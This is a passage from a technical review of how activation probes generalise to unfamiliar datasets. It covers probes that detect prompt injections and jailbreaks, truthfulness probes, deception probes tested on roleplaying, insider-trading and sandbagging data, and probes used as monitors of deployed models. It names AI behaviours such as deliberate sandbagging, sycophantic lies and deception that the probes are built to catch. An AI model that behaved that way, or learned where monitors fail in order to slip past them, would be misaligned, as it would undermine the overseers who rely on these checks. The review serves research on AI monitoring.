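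When Fomin removed the 14 latents, AUROC changed by only 0.001, apparently because other latents compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the datasets lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps detect attacks. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

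#### Why easy benign datasets hide part of the gap

Two collections of ordinary instructions, Dolly and OpenOrca, make up 19% of all the prompts. A probe that had never seen them classified 99.6% and 98.0% of their prompts correctly, so the gap on them cannot exceed 0.4 and 2 points, respectively. Including them therefore shrinks the average gap. It also shrinks the gap in pooled AUROC, because a probe ranks nearly every pair of a malicious prompt and an obviously harmless one correctly.

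Fomin found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, which shows that single-label datasets are not the only cause of the gap. Because the 12.5 is a difference in accuracy, it is not directly comparable with the 8.4 in the first table.

Another weakness of the pooled AUROC is that it compares scores from 17 different probes. Fomin combined the scores from all the folds because a dataset with only one label has no AUROC of its own. But one probe may give higher scores overall than another, so a malicious prompt from one fold can rank below a benign prompt from another even if both probes order the prompts within each dataset correctly. Part of the drop may therefore come from mismatched scales, though an unstable scale is still a real fault in a probe that needs a fixed cut-off.

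#### Variation between the folds

The averages hide large differences between datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, but the Llama probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. Results also varied by model. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the injected instructions in InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Probes on raw activations did better than SAE probes on Llama (an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838) but worse on Gemma (an accuracy of 68.3% against 76.2%).

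Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUROC of 0.912. That interval covers variation between prompts and treats the 17 datasets as fixed. The probes on Llama averaged 80.6% accuracy across the datasets, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so an interval that treats the datasets as the sample is about ±8 points.

*Latent Undertow*, a follow-up study that Fomin co-wrote, gave similar results with more datasets. It reports an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation on 29 datasets and between 0.81 and 0.92 with one dataset left out, depending on the type of probe. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on benign prompts, a linear probe caught 97% of malicious prompts in cross-validation and 39% with one dataset left out. The 39% is an average over the seven datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

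Leaving a dataset out does not guarantee that its contents are new. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, had exact copies in another dataset. When one of the two datasets is left out, the copies in the other stay in the training data. Related datasets cause a milder form of the same problem. Fomin warns that when datasets share a method of construction, the test understates the drop in performance to expect in deployment.

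### Leaving out a whole category

Leaving out all the related datasets at once deals with this problem. Fomin also grouped 12 of the datasets into harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and benign prompts, and left out each group in turn.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (2) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
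| Indirect injections (3) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts (5) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Most of the extra loss was on harmful requests. The activations for AdvBench and HarmBench are unusually similar, so when Fomin left out only one of them, the probe could still learn from the other. On jailbreaks and indirect injections, the related datasets hardly helped. On one set of injected emails, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when Fomin left the other two injection datasets out of training.

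The shift is larger but the sample is smaller, since four categories give only four observations, and one category accounts for most of the effect. Dividing the attacks differently, for example by whether the malicious text comes from the user or from a third party, might have shown another pattern.

### When language, topic and labelling rule change together

Holding out a dataset for testing changes everything about the source at once, which makes the test realistic but its failures hard to explain. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained five types of probe on seven models to predict how well language learners write. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, with each essay labeled on the Common European Framework from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native).

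The metric is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the official levels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An error of two levels is penalized four times as heavily as an error of one. The average over all probes was 0.587 on held-out essays from the same nine collections and 0.379 when the test collection was left out of training. The paper reports a drop of 37.9%, but its two averages give 35%.

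A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336 on new collections, and the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Most of what the activations had added to these simple counts did not carry over.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned features of the collections, such as topic and language, rather than a general representation of proficiency. The results fit this explanation, but they could also reflect differences in how levels were assigned. In one collection, judges compared pairs of essays and the researchers converted the resulting ranking into levels. In another, an essay's level is that of the course the learner attended. If the same essay would be B1 in one collection and B2 in the other, even a perfect measure of proficiency could not match the labels in both.

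The range of levels also differs. Only two of the 806 essays in the Italian collection are above B1, while almost all the essays in one of the English collections are at B1 or higher. Kappa tends to be lower when the true levels are close together, because there is less variation for a probe to predict. Separating these explanations would require essays in several languages on the same topics, rated by the same people.

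Three of the nine collections, the Czech, German and Italian essays, belong to one project, so leaving out the German essays still leaves two closely related collections in the training data.

### Training on each dataset and testing on every other

Training probes on each dataset and testing them on all the others shows which datasets transfer to which. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a large early study of this kind posted on the LessWrong forum in February 2024, used Llama-2-13b-chat and 18 datasets from three earlier papers. The datasets included statements about cities, comparisons of numbers, film reviews, news topics and examination questions. The study trained one probe for each combination of eight methods of finding a linear direction, 18 training datasets and 10 layers, which gave 1,440 probes. Testing each probe on all 18 datasets took about 25,000 evaluations.

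Raw accuracies would have been hard to compare, because some datasets are much harder than others. The study therefore compared each transferred probe with probes trained on the test dataset itself:

1. For each dataset, train a probe with every method at every layer.
2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy on validation examples from that dataset. Its accuracy on the test examples is the threshold.
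3. Divide the accuracy of a probe trained elsewhere by this threshold, and count anything above 100% as 100%.

The result is called recovered accuracy. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% on average. The best probe recovered 92.8%. It used the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, and was trained on questions about the subject category of short encyclopedia entries. The author read this as evidence that the model has a single general notion of truth, but cautioned that it might instead represent truth in different but highly correlated ways across datasets.

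A reader objected in the comments that a random probe might do well by this measure. The author replied that the threshold comes from the best probe for each dataset, so a random one would compare badly. This is true of easy datasets but less so of hard ones. On a two-choice dataset with a threshold of 62.5%, guessing has a recovered accuracy of 80%. A fairer version subtracts the accuracy of guessing from both the probe's accuracy and the threshold. A transferred probe with an accuracy of 76% and a threshold of 95% has a recovered accuracy of 80%, but it recovers only 26 of the 45 points above chance, or 58%. The post does not list the thresholds, so readers cannot convert its figures to the fairer version.

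The 92.8% figure also comes from the best of more than a thousand probes, chosen using these same 18 datasets. The study chose the probe on validation examples and reported its result on test examples, so luck on individual questions in the validation set doesn't inflate the figure. But the probe may still happen to suit these datasets, and the figure would probably be lower on a new one.

Researchers still compare probes with one trained on the test data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) use such a probe as the upper limit for performance on three held-out deception datasets and report how much of the gap to that limit their method closes.

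Testing transfer in both directions between two datasets can reveal asymmetries that leaving one dataset out would hide. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained probes to predict the quality of solutions to mathematics problems. Probes trained on MATH, a set of hard problems, transferred less well to the easier GSM8K than probes trained on GSM8K did to MATH. The paper also reports that yes-or-no labels transferred better than scores from 1 to 5, with F1 scores of 35% to 62% compared with 10% to 25%. But guessing gives about 50% with two equally common labels and about 20% with five, so the difference may come from the number of labels.

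#### Why 306 pairs are not 306 observations

Training a probe on one of 18 datasets and testing it on another gives 18 × 17 = 306 scores. Each dataset is the training set for 17 scores and the test set for another 17, so one dataset with unusual labels affects 34 scores.

A simple model makes the consequence visible. Let the score of a probe trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j be

s_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij

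where μ is the average, a_i is how good dataset i is for training, b_j is how easy dataset j is to transfer to, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to the pair. If these parts are independent, the variance of the average over all pairs is

(σ_a² + σ_b²) / K + σ_e² / (K(K − 1))

Only the last term shrinks with the number of pairs. With 18 datasets and a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.05 for each part, the standard error is 0.017. Treating the 306 scores as independent would give 0.005.

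For a claim about truth in general, the collection in the LessWrong post may be closer to three sources than to 18. The post grouped the datasets by how well they transferred to one another, and the groups matched the three papers the datasets came from. Each paper had its own style of prompt, and one added the same closing phrase to every question.

### Tuning without data that resemble the test

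Before the test, researchers choose a layer, a token position and other settings, normally the ones that do best on validation examples from the training sources. This works when the test examples come from the same sources, because they resemble the validation examples. When the test data differ from the training data, settings that look equally good on validation examples can perform very differently on the test.

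Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, showed this with more than 2,000 probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Their score measures how well a probe's estimates identify unreliable answers. It is 1 if rejecting answers in the order the probe ranks them works as well as rejecting them by their true quality, 0 if it works no better than rejecting at random, and negative if it works worse than random.

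| Activations used | Same source | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Last layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.52 | −0.05 |

The difference between averaging over tokens and using the last token was 0.01 on validation data and 0.16 on unfamiliar data. Because the validation difference was so small, a researcher could easily have preferred the last token by chance.

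Choosing the settings by the scores on the left-out datasets avoids this problem, but those scores can then no longer serve as an unbiased test. Fomin chose layers and positions partly in this way. Average accuracy on Llama ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven combinations tested, and much of the spread came from BIPIA, a dataset of injected instructions on which accuracy ranged from 7% to 63%. The bias was probably small, since the best combination would still have come first without BIPIA.

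A cleaner procedure uses two levels. For each test dataset, the researcher sets it aside, leaves out each of the remaining datasets in turn, and picks the setting with the best average score on the left-out datasets. The researcher then trains a probe with that setting on all the remaining datasets, and only then evaluates it on the test dataset. With 17 datasets, this takes 136 additional probes per setting, one for each pair of omitted datasets. The procedure helps only if the shifts among the training datasets resemble the shift to the test dataset. For example, settings that work best across several sets of short questions may still fail on long documents.

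### When the unfamiliar test is the easier one

A drop in accuracy from 95% to 80% between two test sets may mean that the probe fails on new data, that the second set is harder, or both. In Fomin's table, a probe that had never seen SafeGuard was 96.7% accurate on it, while a probe trained on deepset was only 80.2% accurate on other deepset prompts. Someone who compared only these two numbers would conclude that probes work better on unfamiliar data.

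Probes commonly score slightly higher on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. In the study by Waldis and colleagues, the score for parts of speech was 73.7 in-topic and 74.6 across topics on the model DeBERTa, and 64.0 and 65.5 on RoBERTa. The two setups divide the data differently, so their test examples may not be equally hard.

Holding the test set constant and changing only the training data removes this ambiguity. Stacey and colleagues did this with six test datasets, always using 1,800 training examples. One method still did better when the training data excluded the test set's source (0.35) than when it came from that source (0.30). Training on several datasets may have helped, or the difference may be noise. Test difficulty cannot explain it, because the test examples were the same.

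Their results also show that shifts are hard to rank by size. Their best simple probe scored 0.26 on short answers after training on one dataset from the same task, but 0.35 after training on several datasets from a different task. A change of task is supposedly the larger shift, but the more varied training data may have compensated for it.

### What a claim of robustness can rest on

Studies designed to measure transfer usually include every dataset in both the same-source test and the transfer test, while those that compare methods tend to put most of their datasets in the same-source test.

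| Study | Datasets in same-source tests | Datasets in unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 | 8, in about three families |
| Tillman and Mossing | 3 | 1, split in four ways |
| Waldis and colleagues, main tests | 1 | The same 1, with topics held out |
| Stacey and colleagues | 6 | The same 6, with four kinds of training data |
| Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan | 9 | 9 |
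| Fomin | 17 | 17 |
| *How well do truth probes generalise?* | 18 | 18 |

This imbalance should be reversed. Scores vary much more between unfamiliar datasets than between random parts of familiar ones, so the unfamiliar test needs more datasets to reach the same precision. Probes on image models have a similar problem. *Towards Better Understanding of Domain Shift on Linear-Probed Visual Foundation Models* noted in 2023 that most tests of these probes on unfamiliar data used only a few benchmark datasets and reported only accuracy.

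Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier work on probes for uncertainty. No two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, and 54% tested only one type of shift. Papers that disagree about whether these probes are robust may therefore both be correct for the shifts they tested. Stacey and colleagues recommend testing both a near shift, such as leaving out one dataset, and a far shift, such as training on another task. They also recommend reusing the test sets of earlier papers.

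The design of a test determines which claims of robustness it can support. Altering the inputs can show that a probe still works on text with typos or text in French, provided that the original labels remain correct. Holding out whole datasets from training supports a prediction about how the probe will perform on other datasets collected in similar ways, but the prediction is imprecise with the number of datasets usually tested. If a probe succeeded on all of 17 independent datasets, it could still fail on up to 16% of similar datasets, by the same calculation that gives 31% for eight.

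A claim that a probe is robust also needs a comparison with a method that needs no training data. For short answers, Stacey and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. This method scored 0.57 on Llama in every setting because it doesn't depend on training data. The simple probe on the middle layer scored higher on familiar data, at 0.63, but only 0.46 when tested on a dataset left out of its training. The probe still carried over some information to the new dataset, but a user with answers from an unfamiliar source would have done better with the model's own probability.

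## How the variety of datasets changes what is found

The variety of a study's datasets is how much they differ in ways that could affect a probe. Seventeen datasets of trivia questions are much less varied than seventeen datasets of trivia, medical notes and film reviews. Studies often increase the number and variety of datasets together, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed the result.

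Suppose a researcher can afford 400 labelled training examples. Three training sets of that size would separate the two effects:

| Training set | Datasets | Kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions from one trivia dataset | 1 | 1 |
| 100 questions from each of four trivia datasets | 4 | 1 |
| 100 examples each of trivia, summaries, arithmetic and film reviews | 4 | 4 |

Researchers can measure the effect of using more datasets by comparing results on one trivia dataset with results on four, then replace those four with datasets of four different kinds to measure the effect of variety.

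### Truthfulness probes trained on one dataset and on 41

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (July 2024) trained a probe on activations from Llama-2-7B-chat to separate the dataset's correct answers from its false ones. The probe was right on 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA examples but on only 54.4% of examples from eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave the right result 63% of the time on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

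The researchers then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. The false answers were the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 wrote them for many other tasks. The researchers trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 task types and tested them on the same eight datasets as before, which belong to the other three types (short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion). They also tried adding training data that was more similar to the test datasets.

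| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference between class averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets of other task types | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets of the tested type | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All 49 datasets, including the tested one | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Broadening the training data beyond TruthfulQA improved results by 15 to 20 points. Adding datasets of the same type as the tested dataset made little further difference, but adding the tested dataset itself improved logistic regression by another 8 points.

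Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments to compare the effects of adding datasets and adding examples. Accuracy generally rose when they increased the number of task types from one to 14. When they kept all 41 datasets but cut the training examples from 800 to 10 per dataset, or from roughly 33,000 to about 410 in total, accuracy stayed about the same. The number of examples alone therefore cannot explain the improvement.

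The method needs more labelled data than the figure of 10 examples suggests. Before training the final probe, the researchers used 100 validation examples from each dataset to choose which attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) to read.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more datasets from the effect of more varied ones, because each added task type brought more datasets. A comparison with many datasets of a single type would have separated the two. The count of 49 overstates the number of distinct datasets, since it appears to include six topics from one collection of true and false statements as six datasets.

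### What 70% accuracy implies about a universal truth direction

Liu and colleagues took the result as an encouraging sign that language models have a single direction that separates true from false across tasks. The probes beat guessing on types of task absent from their training data, so they must have learned something that carries over, though how much is harder to judge.

The recovered accuracy of the better probe is 89% (70.5 divided by 79.1), or 70% if only the points above guessing count.

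Asking the model directly, with a few examples in the prompt where they fit, gave 64.8%. The better probe beat this on all eight test datasets, by an average of 5.7 points and a range of 0.9 to 16.5. If the eight datasets are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the average lead is 1.4 to 10.1 points. If the three task types are treated as the sample instead, the interval is −3.7 to 15.5 points, so the experiment does not establish that the probe would beat the model's own answer on a fourth type. The probe's lead also varied between models. It beat the better of two simple baselines by 12.8 points on Mistral-7B but by only 1.2 on Llama-2-13B-chat.

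The test data also resembled the training data more than the division into task types suggests. The training data included Natural Questions and TriviaQA with the answers rewritten as full sentences, and the test data included the original short-answer versions. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for four of the eight test datasets and for several of the training datasets, so a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising how GPT-4 writes plausible false answers.

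On the other hand, 70% may underestimate how well the network separates what it believes from what it doesn't, because a probe cannot read a fact from the activations if the model never learned it. Even fine-tuning the whole model to judge answers, a far more flexible method than a linear probe, reached only 77.7% on unfamiliar task types. The probe's successes and errors therefore don't show whether truth has one direction or many.

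### Information that is missing and information that a probe misses

When a probe fails on a new kind of data, it may have learned the wrong direction, or the network may not separate true from false on that data. More varied training data can fix the first problem but not the second.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests whether gaps in a probe's training data explain its errors by training new probes on the altered statements. If a probe trained on misspelled statements still does badly on other misspelled statements, the cause cannot be a lack of misspellings in its training data. The study used ten models and measured how unusual each set of altered statements was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability.

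On Llama-3.1-8B, probes separated unaltered simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order made the statements less probable. It also fell on three sets of harder questions, and when the researchers prompted the model to judge the statements instead of using a probe. On one of the harder sets, the decline was no less steep when the researchers included only questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form, so a lack of factual knowledge does not explain it.

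Negation gave the opposite result. A small neural network trained and tested on negated statements did about as well as one trained and tested on the originals. The information was still present, so when probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones, the problem is in the probes. Adding negated statements to their training data should therefore help.

The loss from typos and translation is harder to interpret because some of it may come from damaged examples. A typo in a city's name can make it unclear which city the statement is about, and a machine translation can change whether a statement is true. The study notes that several of its alterations are unlikely to occur in normal use.

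### One direction for truth or several

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a linear probe on each of several datasets, tested each probe on the other datasets, and found that the probes transferred poorly. It concluded that models have separate directions for truth in different tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) objected that transfer can fail even when a shared direction exists.

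In an invented example, two numbers describe each activation. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every dataset. The second is +3 for true and −3 for false in dataset 1, but has the opposite signs in dataset 2. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages in dataset 1 gives the second number three times the weight of the first. In dataset 2, it gives true statements a score of 1 − 9 = −8 and false ones +8, so its AUROC is 0. When the researcher trains on both datasets together, the second number averages out and the probe uses only the first, which separates true from false statements in both datasets.

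In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same form, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements.

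Plain and negated statements appear to have opposite truth directions at layer 7 but a shared direction at a middle layer, so a study of only one of these layers would have reached a conclusion that did not hold at the other. An earlier study of layer 12 described truth as two-dimensional. At that layer, two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that does not reverse, explain similar shares of the variation related to truth. Poulis and colleagues regard this two-dimensional structure as a stage in the network's processing rather than a general property of truth.

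The datasets also varied in how much work it takes to decide whether a statement is true. Probes could identify true simple facts in early to middle layers, but needed later layers for arithmetic and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A version with only two cities gave results similar to those for simple facts, probably because the model could check both cities without counting. Datasets with the same subject and almost the same format can therefore test different abilities.

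The threshold for success also affects the findings. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics, tested them on negated ones, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 therefore counts as a success, although most researchers would call it nearly useless. Reporting the AUROC itself is more informative than counting successes.

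Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of truths, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of statement: true by definition, true as a matter of fact, logically valid, true within a work of fiction, and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four. Two other kinds of data gave different results:

- **Sycophantic lies.** The model first answers a science question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
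- **Inverted expectations.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as a lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. A probe trained on the inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds, well below chance. This reversal is partly due to a change in the definition of honesty. The label now records whether the model did what the user expected, which under this prompt means saying something false. A collection can therefore become more varied by including more kinds of text or more meanings of the label, and averaging over both would hide the difference.

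When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did well on each of them. This refutes the argument that poor transfer between datasets rules out a shared direction. It doesn't show that the probe would work on a new kind of lie, because its training data included examples from every tested domain. The corresponding result in the table for Liu and colleagues is the last row, with all 49 datasets.

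The joint probe might also be a sum of narrower directions, each of which works in its own domain. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because of an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Moving the model's activations along most of the narrow directions strengthened its preference for correct answers, but moving them along the general direction weakened it. The effects were small, and the general direction also included information about sycophancy, which the factual test questions did not involve.

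The model also matters, because data that covers a kind of lie reasonably well in one version of a model may cover it poorly in the next. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama-70B, and 0.62 after its developers trained it to act as an assistant.

### Deception probes: three datasets and 30 tests

A false statement counts as deception only if the model is trying to mislead someone. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes on responses in which Llama-3.3-70B played a deceptive character, concealed insider trading, or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

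An independent check in August 2026 used the responses Apollo had released, but took activations from five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained one probe on each of the three datasets and tested it on the other two. Tests on the same dataset used for training gave average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91, while the 30 tests on a different dataset averaged 0.468.

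The 30 tests come from training on each of three datasets and testing on the other two, across five models, so each dataset appears in 20 of the 30 results. A sixth model would have added six tests but no new examples of deception. The sample size is therefore three for a conclusion about deception datasets in general, and five for a conclusion about small models, which come from only two families (Llama and Gemma).

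One combination of datasets also lowers the average considerably. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, with an average of 0.21, while the other 25 tests averaged 0.52. An AUROC of 0.21 is far from chance, since reversing the scores would raise it to 0.79. The probes' scores were therefore systematically related to the labels, but in the wrong direction, and a user would need labelled examples from the new dataset to correct this. The standard errors on these five AUROCs were at most 0.016, but they measure variation between dialogues, not between datasets.

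The responses in the roleplaying dataset are free conversation, while those in the sandbagging dataset are answers to multiple-choice questions. Same-source probes for sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 even on the smallest model, which could mean that some shortcut in the text reveals the label.

The check doesn't refute Apollo's results, because the small models only read responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written. A small model might not represent the intention behind a lie told by a much larger one. Ying and colleagues, working with the 70-billion-parameter model, found that probes trained on their five kinds of statement transferred to most of the earlier honesty tests, which included insider trading, sandbagging and roleplaying. The two studies differ in both model and training data, so it is unclear which difference accounts for the better transfer.

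### Wider collections of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) evaluated probes on ten deception datasets, all with responses written by the tested model. The training examples were simple true and false statements, and the researchers generated 11 more sets of facts to test whether the subject matter made a difference. They conclude that the probes respond to the intention to deceive rather than to the content of the statements.

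One study compared a single probe for all ten datasets with the best probe for each. The researchers chose the single probe using 50 examples set aside from each of three evaluation datasets. To find the best probe for a dataset, they ran every probe on it and reported the highest score. That score is an upper limit on what a specialised probe would achieve in practice, since a user would have to choose one without seeing the test results.

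Researchers may also be unable to add a dataset for reasons unrelated to their budget. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) planned separate datasets for roleplaying, for answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, and for sandbagging. It dropped the sandbagging set because the models rarely complied with instructions to fail on purpose. Researchers can collect only the deception that a model produces, so datasets are likely to lack the kinds that are hard to elicit. If a model later learned to sandbag of its own accord, nobody would have tested the probe on that kind of deception.

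The same paper points out a shortcut in its own data. The honest and deceptive conditions differ only in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation), so a probe could learn to detect a change in style caused by those instructions instead of deception. Adding more datasets with this design would not remove the shortcut, even if their scenarios varied, but varying how researchers elicit the deception might.

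### How far one kind of data covers another

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured whether examples of one kind can replace examples of another. The study covers three properties that a monitor might detect: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The first two properties have four kinds of conversation each, and the third has six. Each kind has its own evaluation set, for a total of 14 sets and 6,462 conversations.

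The kinds of data on high-stakes situations include chatbot conversations, medical records and records of a model using software tools. The kinds of data on instructions each cover a different way of failing to follow them, such as refusing a harmless request or answering the previous question instead of the current one.

Four language models wrote the main training examples, and the probes used activations from Gemma-3-27B. The test has five steps:

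1. Label every training example with its kind.
2. Choose one kind as the target. Train probes on increasing numbers of examples from three sets: the target kind alone, all kinds mixed, and all kinds except the target. Test every probe on the target's evaluation set.
3. Fit a curve to each series of results, A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)). Here n is the number of training examples, L the starting AUROC, U the level the curve approaches, and k its steepness. At n = m, the probe has made half its total gain, so m is the half-gain size.
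4. Calculate R, the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of the target kind alone. If any kind is as useful as any other, R is about 1. If only the target kind helps and the set contains K kinds in equal numbers, only one example in K is useful and R is about K.
5. Calculate G, the AUROC gained without the target kind as a share of the gain from the full mixed set.

A third measure, T, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of example and tested on the other kinds in the same set. It doesn't require learning curves. The table gives medians for the generated examples, then for real examples from the same sources as the evaluation sets.

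| Measure | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, target kind alone | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| R | 1.2 / 1.5 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 5.3 / 4.7 |
| G | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.51 |
| T | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

Learning a single kind of conversation takes about the same number of examples for all three properties. The properties differ in how much examples of other kinds help. For high-stakes situations, one kind nearly covers the rest. For instructions, a mixed set needs about five times as many examples as a set made for the target, close to the six times expected if the kinds could not replace one another at all. On generated examples, Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in half-gain size between instructions and the other two properties to this lack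 of coverage, and on real examples 66%.

No single kind of instruction covers another, but the five other kinds together still provided half to two-thirds of the gain. Coverage can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusal was near chance on the other failures, but probes trained on the other failures kept 85% of the gain on refusals.

Since T is easy to compute, Checkervarty suggests using it to estimate R before generating a large dataset:

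R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instructions, the real examples give 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The generated examples give 3.0, while the median measured value across the six kinds was 6.3 (one kind had too few examples to measure). Across all kinds, the estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 on real examples and 8 of 13 on generated ones. It is a rough guide to how much data to generate. It is also slightly less independent of real data than Checkervarty claims, because real examples from the evaluation sources were used to decide when to stop training the probes behind the generated T values.

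#### Why the three properties may differ

With only three properties, the reason for their order is uncertain. Checkervarty argues that the order comes from the properties themselves, because the kinds of high-stakes conversation look as different from one another as the kinds of instruction failure do.

The way the datasets were built may also contribute. In the evaluation data for instructions, each pair of examples has the same user message and differs only in the reply, so the topic cannot predict the label. Three of the four harmful sets are paired in the same way. The high-stakes examples are not paired, because the label depends on the situation itself, and words about death or surgery could help a probe in several kinds of conversation. Transfer is highest where a probe can use the topic, and the paired datasets have the lowest transfer. A fairer comparison would need high-stakes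 examples that discuss the same topics as low-stakes ones.

### From training data to evaluation data

Liu and colleagues varied the training data, as did Checkervarty. Using their results to choose evaluation data means assuming that the better a probe trained on one kind of data works on another, the more a test on the first kind reveals about the second. This assumption is fairly safe where transfer is poor, as with instructions. A good result on refusals is weak evidence about replies that contradict a document, so an evaluation has to include both.

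Even where transfer is good, one evaluation set may not be enough. Checkervarty's generated high-stakes examples have a T of 0.98, but after training on 590 examples of all four kinds, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.964 to 0.980 on the chatbot conversations and the two medical sets, and 0.820 on the records of tool use. Testing on the first three alone would have given an average of 0.971 and missed the weakness. Similarly, three of the results on the harmful sets were between 0.929 and 0.971, and one was 0.736.

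Checkervarty's analysis of 383 learning curves supports this distinction. How quickly a probe learns depends more on the property than on the evaluation set. The property accounts for 34% of the variance in half-gain size on a logarithmic scale, while differences between evaluation sets for the same property account for 8%. The level a probe eventually reaches depends more on the evaluation set, which accounts for 24% of the variance, compared with 3% for the property. A researcher may therefore need only a few kinds of data to train a high-stakes probe but all of them to find out where it works.

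T measures how well one type of probe transfers, so comparing probing methods requires separate evidence. Even if two methods both transfer well, their ranking could reverse on tool-use records.

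## Choosing datasets for probes that monitor deployed models

For a monitor, the target population is the traffic its own model will receive, which public datasets rarely resemble.

| Feature | Common in test data | Common in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A question or a short conversation | Anything up to the model's limit, about a million tokens for Gemini |
| Turns | One message | Conversations whose purpose emerges over several turns |
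| Language | Mostly English | Whatever the users speak |
| Typing | Clean text | Typing or grammatical errors in over 40% of messages, by an estimate that *Latent Undertow* cites |
| Harmful share | About half | Often far below 1% |
| Change over time | None | New users, uses, attacks and versions of the model |

A new model has no traffic to sample before its release. A company with an earlier product can use that product's traffic, but people may ask a more capable model for different things. Harmful requests are so rare that a random sample may contain none. People who want to get past a monitor can only start adapting to it once it is running.

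### Short prompts, long prompts and other shifts

Kramár and colleagues had unusually good access to traffic for their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took ordinary short prompts from one Google product for training and from another for testing, after removing personal information. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks. The researchers created the long prompts by adding whole software repositories to short requests, and the benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

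The table gives error rates for four probes on nine kinds of test data. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, while the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The windowed probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average for each ten-token window and takes the highest.

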